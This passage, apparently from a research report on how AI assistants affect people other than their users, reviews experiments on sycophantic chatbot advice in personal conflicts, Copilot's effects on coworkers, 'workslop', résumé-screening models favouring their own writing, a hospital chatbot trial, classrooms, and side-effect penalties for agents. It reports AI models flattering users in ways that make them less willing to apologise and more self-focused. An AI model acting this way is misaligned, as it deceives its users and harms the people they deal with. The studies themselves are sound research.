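| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale, so they are not shares of people who changed their minds. In the live chat, the 10% fall was about half a point, from roughly 4.9 to 4.4. (The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues released in 2025 under the same title has only the experiments with 804 and 800 people.)

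Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply significantly changed either rating. Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the preprint's two experiments, they were also 13% more willing to return to the flattering model.

A developer who chose between these models by user ratings would therefore pick the one whose users were less willing to make amends, which in the imagined disputes meant apologising to someone most readers thought they had wronged. A per-user evaluation based on ratings would count the flattery as an improvement, even though it went against the other person's interests.

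This result is stronger evidence against using satisfaction ratings to evaluate agents than against making agents loyal to their users, because the user's interests do not necessarily conflict with the other person's. Someone who loses a friend because they never apologised is worse off too, so a loyal agent would also have reason to avoid flattery.

### What the experiments could not measure

Cheng and colleagues did not survey the other person in any of these conflicts. Someone who feels less willing to apologise today may still apologise next week, and the other person may not want or accept an apology. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), Cheng predicts only that people "might be worse at handling their interpersonal relationships".

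The messages participants wrote to the other person come closest to measuring behaviour. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of cases after unflattering advice and 50% after flattering advice. The gap is large, but writing an apology for an experiment is much easier than apologising to an angry relative.

The experiments also compared approval only with disapproval, without a neutral reply or a group that got no advice. If people who consult nobody would rate their willingness to repair a conflict at 4.4, then flattery changed nothing, and the whole half-point gap is a benefit of the disapproving model. If they would rate it at 4.9, the gap is entirely damage from flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to create.

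Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tried to solve this by having an AI model remove any approving language from the neutral replies. In their experiment with 1,099 people, users who had one conversation with a flattering model did not blame the other person more, or see that person's perspective less well, than users who talked to a neutral model. Their questions differed slightly from those of Cheng and colleagues, but the result suggests that some of the gap in the earlier study may have come from the disapproving model.

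Conlon and Schwardmann gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to pay into a shared fund and how much money to give another player. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI model or decided alone. The model gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chat. A more flattering version of the model weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to push people apart.

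This counts against the fear that flattery always makes people more extreme, but it doesn't show that others benefit. Suppose a generous player plans to give a stranger $5 and a selfish one plans to give $1. If advice changes these amounts to $4 and $2, the choices move closer together, but strangers still get $3 on average. A money game also has little in common with a quarrel between partners.

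Participants in this experiment found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. So users may prefer approval to disapproval but not want more flattery than they already get.

### Three weeks of flattering advice

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, because a single conversation can't show whether advice gradually changes a relationship. They randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. They asked the AI groups to have 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics chosen because approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

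Users of the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people. Users of the flattering version also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI model as to close friends and family.

Users' satisfaction dropped slightly, but nobody asked their friends, who might not have noticed or might have found the users more impatient. The advice itself gives more reason for concern, because the flattering version's suggestions were more self-focused and less considerate of others, and its users reported stronger intentions to follow them.

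Friends may also get fewer chances to disagree. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a flattering model felt less need to discuss the problem further than those who had talked to a neutral one. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. If they skip that conversation, they may not hear from someone who would have told them to apologise.

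Offering users a choice may not help. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Chatbots in real arguments

Users can cite a chatbot's agreement when they argue with other people. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, interviewed 17 young adults in the US who had mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. One man said he used ChatGPT's support when he confronted people: "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident". He would tell the other person that they could ask it too. That person then has to argue against what looks like an independent opinion, although it is based only on the user's account.

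The same man also described apologising after the chatbot told him he was in the wrong in a quarrel. Another participant did not want the chatbot to make the other person seem like a villain. Some users evidently want the chatbot to be fair to the other person, even if flattering answers get higher ratings on average.

In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. Only 26 came from partners on the receiving end, and 24 of those raised questions of authenticity or hidden AI use. Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which tend to find complaints, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that a partner may object to the use of AI even when the message is kind.

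Other users say AI helped them understand someone. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle relationships. One was a blind man whose parents had refused to let him attend his grandfather's funeral, and he thought they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and worried about his safety in the crowd. As a result, he became more willing to talk to them and felt closer to his family.

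About half of the participants thought AI had little or no effect on their relationships. A few worried that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems. Wan and Hwang studied only the people who sought advice, so the parents' view of events is missing. The AI model did not have their account either, and its charitable explanation could have been wrong. But one participant described discovering that her own mother had asked AI how to talk to her. She was so moved that she almost cried.

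Users may also be able to practise empathic communication with AI. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people who got feedback from an AI coach responded more empathically in later personal and work-related conversations.

### When both partners use the chatbot

A couple can avoid the problem of one-sided accounts by using a chatbot together. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 36 couples to one of three versions of a chatbot that led them through personal questions. The first version only asked the questions. The second added encouragement and guidance on how to answer. The third also prompted each partner to respond supportively to what the other had said.

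Both partners rated their closeness before and after by choosing between pictures of two overlapping circles. Couples opened up more with the second version than with the basic one, but closeness rose significantly only with the third.

The third version's sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, compared with 42 for the basic version, so the extra time together may explain some of the benefit. Jiang and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small. They studied only one session, had no group that talked without a chatbot, and did not ask couples to resolve a quarrel. Both partners also used the chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about someone whose partner consults a chatbot alone. It suggests that prompts to consider the other person can matter more than general warmth.

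### Experiments that measured the conversation partner

Researchers have measured the effect on the other person in simpler settings. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) recruited 219 pairs of people online to discuss a policy issue by text. They randomly decided, separately for each person, whether to show "smart replies", short suggested answers that can be sent with a tap. In some pairs neither person saw suggestions, in some one did, and in some both did. Nobody knew whether their partner had them.

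The researchers used the random assignment in a technique called instrumental variable analysis. Partners who had access to suggestions used them more, and any resulting difference in how the other person rated them must come from that use. Simply comparing people whose partners used many suggestions with people whose partners used few would not have shown this, because friendlier partners might choose to use more.

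When someone used more suggested replies, their conversation partner rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them. Having suggestions did not significantly affect how people rated their own partners on either measure. An evaluation that asked only users for these ratings would therefore have missed the benefit.

By contrast, the more someone believed that their partner was using suggestions, the less cooperative and close they rated that partner, even after allowing for actual use. People guessed poorly, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. Suspicion was not randomly assigned, so an unfriendly partner may have seemed more like a machine. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, suggests that people object mainly to the idea that someone has outsourced personal effort.

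In a second experiment with 291 pairs, negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions did. The effect came from people sending the suggestions, since it nearly vanished when the researchers excluded those messages from the analysis.

BYU News' *AI powered chat assistance elevates online conversation quality, BYU study finds* describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people discussed politics with someone who disagreed with them. An AI model offered some of them more considerate ways to phrase their messages, and they accepted 2,742 of its suggestions. The partners of people who used the suggestions reported better conversations and were more willing to listen to the other side.

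These experiments show that researchers can measure an effect on the other person, and that the effect can be good. But the participants were strangers, the conversations were short and the AI models were much weaker than today's. The models also suggested wording, whereas a personal agent might advise someone to confront a brother or stop answering his calls. That advice affects the brother through the user's decision, and polite phrasing may do little to soften the effect.

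### A study that surveys both people

None of these experiments randomly assigned advice about a real conflict and then asked the other person what happened. A study that did so might work like this:

1. Recruit people who have an unresolved conflict with a partner, relative or friend, and ask the other person to take part too, using the safeguards described earlier for surveying non-users. Exclude anyone who reports violence or fear.
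2. Before assignment, collect both people's accounts and ask independent readers to judge who is at fault.
3. Randomly assign the person seeking advice to a flattering adviser, a neutral one, one that asks about the other person's side, or no AI.
4. A week later, ask what the user did, such as apologising, confronting the other person or cutting off contact.
5. Survey both people after two, six and twelve weeks.

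The main outcome should be the other person's report of whether the conflict has been resolved and how fairly they feel treated. The surveys could also ask participants about both their own verbal aggression and their partner's, as in *SpeakSoftly* (2026), a study of an AI model that intervenes in couples' conflicts. At the end, the researchers should ask the other person whether they suspected AI was involved, since suspicion might affect their answers.

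The judgements of fault help to interpret the results. The other person probably loses out when a user who was in the wrong doesn't apologise, but if the other person was in the wrong, an apology may mean that the user gave in to unfair pressure. Some separations are justified, so the study should not count every breakup as harm.

Assigning people to receive bad advice raises an ethical problem, which Cheng and colleagues limited by having participants discuss fairly minor conflicts. A follow-up study could also make its flattering adviser no more flattering than a popular product, so that participants would get no worse advice than they could easily get outside the study.

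The study would have to be large. Suppose that flattery reduces written apologies by 25 per 100 users, as in the earlier experiments. If half of those apologies would have been delivered, and two thirds of the delivered ones would have settled the conflict, flattery would leave about 8 more conflicts per 100 unresolved. The study would need about 600 pairs in each group, or 2,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of conflicts resolved from 50% to 42%. If a fifth of the other people drop out, it would have to recruit 3,000 pairs.

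But the 25-point gap came from comparing flattery with disapproval. If the gap between flattery and a neutral adviser is half as large, the study needs about four times as many pairs. Researchers could first run a cheaper pilot on a platform for conversation experiments such as Dyadic (Markowitz, 2026), which can suggest replies to one person during a live chat and survey the participants about the interaction. A pilot could show within an hour whether the advice changes how someone treats a friend, helping researchers decide whether the twelve-week study is worth its cost.

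## Evidence from workplaces, hiring, clinics and classrooms

Office software records who emails whom, how long people spend reading and when a document stops changing, so an employer can track an AI user's coworkers without asking them anything. Microsoft collected such records in a trial of Copilot, its AI assistant for email, meetings and documents, and coworkers appeared unharmed. In surveys, however, many people who receive AI-generated work report losing hours to it. Both findings could be right, because the trial and the surveys measured different things and the trial gave Copilot to very few people in each team.

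### Microsoft's trial of Copilot

Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave Copilot to a random half of them for six months. The May 2025 version of *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and two colleagues, reports that access to Copilot in this trial cut the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. Many people with access seldom used it. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week for those who became regular users because of the trial, meaning that they used Copilot in at least half the weeks.

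A revision from November 2025 again reports time saved on email, and no negative spillovers on the work patterns of close coworkers.

Some results in the May version also concern coworkers, although they come from the users' own records. Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, and no more slowly, which suggests they didn't save time by neglecting colleagues. Regular users finished documents they wrote with others about three days sooner, compared with an average of twelve days. The only sign of harm to other people was that workers with access arrived late or left early at about one more meeting in every 200.

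### How the researchers identified coworkers

Dillon and colleagues used the logs to identify each worker's close coworkers. For each pair of people, they counted joint meetings, calls, emails, chats and shared documents, divided each count by the firm's average, and added up the five results. A pair with average contact of every kind scores 5. Anyone who scored above 8 with a worker counted as a close coworker, up to 15 people per worker. The average worker had seven close coworkers.

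This method selects people in frequent contact, who may not be those most exposed to harm. Someone in the legal department who receives one long, unreliable report a month would probably fall below the threshold.

The logs also omit much of what happens to the coworkers they do cover. Dillon and colleagues measured how people spent their time, not the quality of their work. They calculated email time from sessions, which end once a person goes 15 minutes without opening a message. A colleague who reads an AI-written email in one minute and then spends an hour on the phone correcting its figures adds very little to email time. Meetings count only if they take place in Microsoft Teams, and the meeting results exclude ten firms that mainly used other software. Only 2,525 workers used Word enough to be included in the document results.

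### What one Copilot user in a team can reveal

Each firm could buy at most 300 Copilot licences during the trial, so the median worker had only one close coworker with access, or 11.9% of their close coworkers. People with access used Copilot in 41% of weeks on average. If those coworkers used it at the same rate, only about 5% of a typical worker's close coworkers were using it in any given week.

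At such a low saturation, even a serious spillover could be too small to detect. Suppose each user saves 1.3 hours a week on email by sending careless messages that take seven close coworkers a total of 1.3 extra hours to sort out. Each coworker then loses 11 minutes. If everyone had Copilot, each worker would lose 11 minutes to each of seven colleagues, or 1.3 hours in total, which would cancel the whole saving.

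In the trial, however, a typical worker would have lost only the 11 minutes. The standard error of the estimated effect on users' email time was about as large, at 0.19 hours. If a comparison of coworkers were about as precise, it would detect the loss only about 17% of the time. The comparison between people with and without Copilot would not reveal the loss either, because both groups have colleagues who use it.

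Dillon and colleagues also checked whether Copilot's effects depended on the share of a worker's close coworkers who had access. Copilot saved 1.43 hours of email a week for workers above the median share of 11.9% and 1.16 hours for those below it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even above the median, only 37% of close coworkers had access on average, which Dillon and colleagues caution may be too few to detect effects on whole teams.

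This check shows whether Copilot's benefit to its user depends on how many colleagues have it, not whether it harms those colleagues. In the crowded office, the direct effect was two hours at every saturation, so the same check would have found nothing wrong. The share of coworkers with access was also not random, so comparing the two groups' working weeks directly is risky. Randomly varying the saturation between teams would solve both problems.

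The trial is therefore reassuring for a firm that wants to give a few people an assistant for summarising and drafting text. It is much weaker evidence about giving one to everybody, or about today's agents, which can book rooms and write to colleagues with less supervision.

### Surveys of people who receive "workslop"

The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. Their preprint, *Workslop*, reports a representative survey of 962 full-time American desk workers, 38% of whom said they had received workslop from colleagues. These recipients spent an average of about 3.4 hours a month understanding, discussing, revising or redoing it.

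BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* gives similar figures. Of 1,150 workers surveyed, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. Those two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who received workslop, because $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to $22.3 million a year. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

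According to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, 40% of this work comes from peers, 18% goes from staff to their managers and 16% goes from managers to staff. Staff may find it especially hard to send a poor draft back to their manager.

*These 2 kinds of employees are emerging in the AI-generated 'workslop' era* (Coacci, 2025) reports that about half of those surveyed saw colleagues who sent workslop as less creative, capable or reliable. Sending workslop therefore harms the sender too, so an agent loyal to its user would have a reason to warn against sending an unchecked draft.

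Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock mainly blame management for workslop in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026). In the preprint's survey, people were more likely to send workslop if their employers encouraged them to use AI, if they had little say over using it, or if they did not feel safe speaking up at work. These are correlations, but they suggest that the same tool could burden coworkers much more in some companies than in others.

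In the same survey, 52.7% of workers admitted sending some workslop, while 38% said they had received any. One sender can reach many people, so we might expect more recipients than senders. Senders may have been counting minor cases, or recipients may not always have recognised AI-generated work. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) describes research that makes the second explanation plausible. Hwang and colleagues found that workers tend not to volunteer that they used AI because they assume clients can tell. Other studies found that people who disclose AI use seem less competent and less trustworthy, which gives senders a reason to stay quiet. Recipients answering a survey can therefore miss AI work, and they can also blame AI for bad work that a person wrote.

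### The burden that AI adds

The survey figures measure the gross burden, which includes all the time people spend on a bad piece of work, even if the sender's own attempt would also have needed repair. Employees were producing poor memos, slides and emails long before AI (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025), so the net burden is only the time that AI adds.

In *Stop the workslop*, Jacobs quotes a rough estimate from BetterUp researcher Alex Liebscher that employees spend nearly two hours on each instance, "about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI". On that estimate, the sender's use of AI adds only about a sixth of the time. The table applies this fraction to the preprint's figures.

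| Burden | Gross | Net, at one sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Each instance | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| Each recipient, per month | 3.4 hours | 34 minutes |
| Average desk worker, per week | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |

The last row spreads the recipients' lost time over all desk workers, including the 62% who said they had received no workslop.

The 20 minutes could be too low. It applies only if the sender would otherwise have sent something written without AI, but AI also makes it easier to send reports that nobody would have bothered to write. For those, the whole two hours is extra. If a quarter of instances were like this, the average net burden would be 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 20 = 45 minutes. The estimate could also be too high, because nobody can observe what the sender would have written without AI, and an annoyed recipient may overestimate how good it would have been.

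An experiment could measure the net burden without asking anyone to imagine that draft. An employer would randomly assign an AI tool to some report writers, and recipients, without knowing who has the tool, would log the time they spend on a random sample of the reports they receive. The sample would also include good AI drafts that save recipients time, which are missing from the surveys because those cover only work that the recipient considers bad.

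### How both findings could be true

A net burden of three minutes a week is far too small to show up in the Copilot trial, where the standard error for email time was 11 minutes. Even the gross average of 18 minutes would be hard to detect, particularly since people deal with bad work in conversations and in programs that the logs don't cover. The trial's result is therefore compatible with the survey responses.

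The burden is also uneven. An average of 18 minutes a week across all desk workers means about 47 minutes for each recipient, and some presumably lose much more. The trial might find no average change in coworkers' weeks even if a few people regularly had to redo others' reports.

The two sources also cover different periods. The trial took place during Copilot's first year, when workers used it mainly in meetings and for email. The surveys came later and asked about work made with any AI tool, including chatbots that employees had chosen themselves. AI-written reports may have become more common between the trial and the surveys.

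Judging by a rough comparison of the figures, AI tools at work probably save more time than they waste, unless a large share of workslop is work that nobody would otherwise have sent. Access to Copilot saved 78 minutes a week on email. If every desk worker saved that much, the gross burden of 18 minutes would cancel less than a quarter of the saving. If only a quarter of workers did, the average saving would be about 20 minutes, roughly equal to the gross burden but still well above the net burden. Even with an overall saving, the colleague who does the repairs loses time while someone else gains it.

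### Effects on how coworkers treat each other

AI may also change working relationships in ways that neither hours nor complaints capture. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that people who use AI for work tasks become less inclined to ask colleagues for help. This could benefit a colleague who was tired of interruptions, but it could also leave them with less influence over the work and fewer chances to get to know people.

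Part of the reason may be that colleagues can't see what someone has done with a private AI model. One participant said that asking for help after using AI alone felt "more like of an imposition" on a colleague's time. A workspace that colleagues could see made asking easier, because participants didn't have to explain the problem from scratch and could show that they had already tried to solve it. These are users' intentions and impressions, so they don't establish whether colleagues received fewer requests or minded.

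*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomized experiments that observed interactions between people more directly. Exposure to AI affected the words teammates shared, what they paid attention to, how they understood the task and how cohesive the team was. The effects appeared across different tasks and with AI of different quality. A trial that tracks only the user's output would miss these effects, whether they help or hurt the team.

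### Applicants who write their own letters

In hiring, AI can hurt people who have never met its users. A cover letter written for a particular job used to take effort, so it gave employers some evidence that the applicant was able and interested. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for jobs. Employers there would pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job before large language models arrived, but not afterwards.

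Suppose 50 strong and 50 weak applicants compete for 50 jobs. Before AI, 40 of the strong applicants and 10 of the weak ones write a tailored letter, and employers hire those 50. With AI, all 100 send a tailored letter and employers have to choose at random, so on average they hire 25 strong applicants instead of 40.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants hired | 40 | 25 |
| Weak applicants hired | 10 | 25 |

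A strong applicant who still writes a careful letter by hand goes from being sure of getting a job to having a 50% chance. A study comparing this person with AI users would find no harm, because employers can't tell their letters apart and both have a 50% chance. Only a comparison with the market before AI would show the loss. Among applicants, the loss is a transfer, since 50 people get jobs either way. There is also a net loss, because employers hire 15 fewer strong workers.

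Galdin and Silbert estimated the size of this effect with a model of the Freelancer.com market. They simulated the extreme case, in which written applications carry no information about ability. Employers then hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation groups applicants by ability, so it doesn't separately measure what happens to people who apply without AI. Some of the workers who gain may be capable people who write badly in English, though the model suggests that employers get worse matches overall.

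Applicants without AI face a more direct disadvantage when an employer uses AI to screen résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models tend to choose résumés they generated over equally good ones written by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

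That gap is larger than non-users' loss because it also includes users' gain. For example, if half of all applicants can make the shortlist and all are equally qualified, everyone has a 50% chance without AI. Using the upper figure, if half of the applicants use the employer's model, their chance rises to 62% and everyone else's falls to 38%. The gap is 24 percentage points, but non-users are 12 points worse off than before. If 90% of applicants use the model, users have a 52% chance and non-users 32%, so users are only 2 points better off than they were without AI, while non-users are 18 points worse off.

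Employers can reduce this harm even if applicants keep using AI. Xu and colleagues used simple measures to cut models' bias towards their own writing by more than half. The harm depends on both the applicant's AI system and the employer's, so testing either one alone would miss it.

### Patients who consult a chatbot first

A hospital experiment in China is one of the few trials designed to measure effects on non-users. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits over a month. They randomly divided physicians into two groups. In one group, a random half of each physician's patients could use a chatbot before the appointment, and in the other, no patients could.

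In this two-stage design, the difference between the two groups' patients without access measures the spillover.

The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer could be sued for recommending a drug that does harm, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test.

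Physicians' decisions shifted in the same direction. Being offered the chatbot lowered a patient's chance of getting a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only those who used the chatbot, their chance of a prescription fell by about 27 points (4.6/0.17).

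Patients without access to the chatbot had the same clinical outcomes whether or not their physician also saw people with access. The differences between the two groups of physicians disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. If repeated contact with chatbot users had changed a physician's habits, the effect should have appeared in both comparisons.

This is better evidence of no spillover than the Copilot trial provides, because Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the physicians' exposure. But exposure was again low. Half of the patients were offered the chatbot and 17% of those used it, so only about one patient in twelve arrived with its advice. If physicians would prescribe to everyone 27 percentage points less often when all their patients used the chatbot, and the change grew in proportion to the share who did, the spillover at this exposure would be only 2.3 points. Chen and colleagues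 limit their conclusion to the exposure rate they tested.

The comparison between physicians would also miss some harms. All the physicians worked in one hospital, so if extra tests lengthened the laboratory's queue, patients in both groups would wait longer and the difference between them would be zero. The trial would need a second hospital without the chatbot to detect this. Benefits could also spread beyond the hospital, since fewer unnecessary antibiotics would slow the growth of resistant bacteria.

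Results were mixed for the physicians, who are also non-users. In surveys, they said patients with chatbot access were easier to talk to and described their symptoms more clearly, but were less likely to follow advice. Those patients reported lower satisfaction and less smooth communication. The survey samples were small, and several of these estimates are imprecise. Clinicians surveyed for the workslop research complained about long AI-generated reports in which patients diagnosed themselves from fitness-tracker data. Using a chatbot to describe a symptom may save a physician time, but using it to write ten pages of speculation adds work, so evaluators should test the two uses separately.

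### Classmates who do not use AI

Researchers rarely measure what happens to students who don't use AI when their classmates do. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) comes closer than most studies because Gallegos expected students to influence each other and planned for it. He built a study assistant for an econometrics course in Chile and ran two randomized trials with about 300 students.

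In the first, emails encouraged a third of the students to use the assistant before the midterm exam. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but grades did not improve. In the second, half of the students got advice on using the assistant as a tutor, for example by asking for practice questions and checking its answers. They scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the final exam and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass.

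Gallegos asked students whether they had passed the advice on to classmates. If they had, an ordinary comparison of the randomly assigned groups would understate the advice's value, as may have happened with coauthors in the study of academic writing. To correct for this, Gallegos counts every student who received the advice as exposed, whatever the source, and uses the random assignment to estimate the effect of exposure.

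The correction works only if a student's assignment affects grades solely through that student's own exposure to the advice. It can't account for a classmate who never receives the advice but is worse off because others do. The trial also had few clear non-users, because university rules required that every student have access to the assistant.

**Grading on a curve** is the easiest way for this to happen. Suppose a course always passes 60 of its 100 students, and 50 of the 100 get useful advice from an AI tutor. If 33 of those 50 pass, only 27 of the others can. A trial would show a gain of 12 percentage points, from 54% to 66%, but no more students pass than before. Half of the apparent gain comes from the fall in the other students' pass rate from 60% to 54%. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing raw marks, as long as the exam doesn't get harder as students improve. But students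 who fail because of the curve are still worse off, even if they learned as much as they would have otherwise.

A student who shares an AI model's clear explanation may help a friend who never uses the model. Sharing a finished solution may raise the friend's homework mark but lower their exam result, so a study would need to measure both. In group work, a weak AI-generated contribution resembles workslop. The other members have to repair it or accept a lower mark, and they may not know where it came from.

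**Teachers' time for students** could also increase or decrease. Students who ask an AI tutor their routine questions leave the teacher with more time for everyone else. But if teachers spend that time checking for cheating, all students lose it, including those who did their own work.

**False suspicion** falls on honest students. In an invented example, a teacher runs 200 essays through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If AI wrote 40 of the essays, the detector flags 32 of them and about 3 honest ones. If AI wrote only 10, it flags 8 of them and about 4 honest ones, so a third of the accused students are innocent. A teacher with no reason to suspect AI use would not have run the detector, so classmates can suffer even where few people use AI. A study should therefore count accusations against students who wrote their own work.

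Researchers could measure most of these effects with records that schools already keep, such as raw marks, attendance at office hours and misconduct cases. The main difficulty is randomization. Gallegos's course had only seven sections, too few for a reliable trial that randomizes whole sections. Students in different sections also talk to each other and may compete for the same grades. A convincing trial would have to randomize many separate courses or schools and collect results from every student in them.

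## Ways to include third parties in an agent's objective

Suppose a trial finds that an agent saves its user an hour a week and takes an hour from two coworkers. A developer can change this by altering the agent's objective, the rule that ranks its possible actions. Researchers have proposed several formulas that take other people into account, but none works in every case.

### A weight or a cap

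Ana's agent has to find rooms for client meetings whose times are still uncertain. It can hold three rooms all week, hold one, or wait until each client confirms. Ben and Cleo need the same rooms. The table gives invented figures for the minutes each person gains or loses per week, compared with Ana having no agent.

| Action | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 1 |
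|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold three rooms | +60 | −50 | −10 | **60** | 24 | 0 |
| Hold one room | +40 | −10 | −10 | 40 | **28** | 20 |
| Wait | +25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | **25** |

The scores come from a weighted sum:

U(user) + λ × U(non-users)

Here U(user) is Ana's gain, U(non-users) is the total for Ben and Cleo, and λ is the third-party weight. Only Ana counts at λ = 0, while a minute of Ben's time counts as much as a minute of hers at λ = 1. Holding three rooms scores 60 − 60λ, holding one scores 40 − 20λ, and waiting scores 25. The agent should therefore hold three rooms if λ is below 0.5, hold one if λ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and wait if λ is above 0.75. Even at λ = 1, Ana is better off than without an agent.

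A weighted sum lets one non-user's gain cancel another's loss. If an action took 50 minutes from Ben and gave 50 to Cleo, the two effects would add up to zero. A developer who objects to this can count only the losses, and the same action would then score 50λ lower.

The other common approach is to maximise the user's benefit subject to a cap on harm:

maximise U(user), provided that no non-user loses more than c

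With a cap of 15 minutes, the agent can't hold three rooms, because Ben would lose 50 minutes, so its best remaining action is to hold one. A cap of 5 minutes would make it wait, and a cap of 60 would let it hold all three. Since an agent rarely knows these losses exactly, a realistic cap would limit the chance of a large loss, for example to 5%.

The weight lets a large enough gain to the user justify any amount of harm to one person, whereas the cap limits the harm to each person regardless of the user's gain. If holding three rooms saved Ana ten hours, the 15-minute cap would still forbid it. However, the cap does not account for how many people are harmed. Suppose ten coworkers would each lose 10 minutes if the agent held one room. The weighted sum at λ = 0.6 is then 40 − 60 = −20, so the agent should wait, but the cap still allows it to hold the room.

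A cap on each agent would not have helped in the crowded office of 20. Each agent takes only nine minutes a week from each coworker, which is within a 15-minute cap, but in total each person loses nearly three hours. A high enough weight λ could prevent this. Each agent gains its user 1.85 hours and takes 2.85 from the other workers, so it should hold back if λ is above 1.85/2.85, or about 0.65. The threshold for the handover notes that Ana and Ben write for each other is only 1/3, so an agent with a λ of 0.5 would tell Ana to write the notes but would still crowd the meeting rooms.

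### Penalties for side effects

Both formulas require an estimate of what other people gain or lose. AI safety researchers have tried to avoid needing this estimate by penalising an agent for changing the world more than its task requires.

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalises an agent for putting possible future states of the world out of reach. The penalty for ending up in state x, when doing nothing would have led to state b, is

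(1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

where the sum runs over all possible states s, |S| is the number of states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent could get from x to s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and smaller the longer the trip. The agent's objective is its task reward minus β times this penalty, where β sets how cautious it is.

Suppose there are five possible future states, each one step away if the agent does nothing, and each step multiplies a state's reachability, R, by 0.9. Two of the states require a shared file. If the agent permanently deletes the file, R for those two states falls from 0.9 to 0, and the penalty is (0.9 + 0.9)/5 = 0.36. If it moves the file to the trash, those states are two steps away instead of one, so R falls to 0.81 and the penalty is (0.09 + 0.09)/5 = 0.036. The agent therefore has a reason to choose the trash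 even if it doesn't know who owns the file.

The same formula fails with meeting rooms. Ana's agent can cancel a booking in one step, so it can still easily reach a state in which Ben has a room, and the penalty is tiny. Ben can't cancel the booking, but the formula doesn't measure what Ben can do.

Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, looks at how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. In a simplified form, the penalty is

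(1/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

where n is the number of extra goals and Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. Suppose one goal is to hold a meeting this afternoon. The agent has a 60% chance of managing it if it does nothing and a 100% chance if it grabs all the rooms, which makes the penalty 0.4. This formula discourages hoarding, since hoarding increases the agent's power. But it penalises changes in either direction, so an agent that already held the rooms would face the same 0.4 penalty for releasing them.

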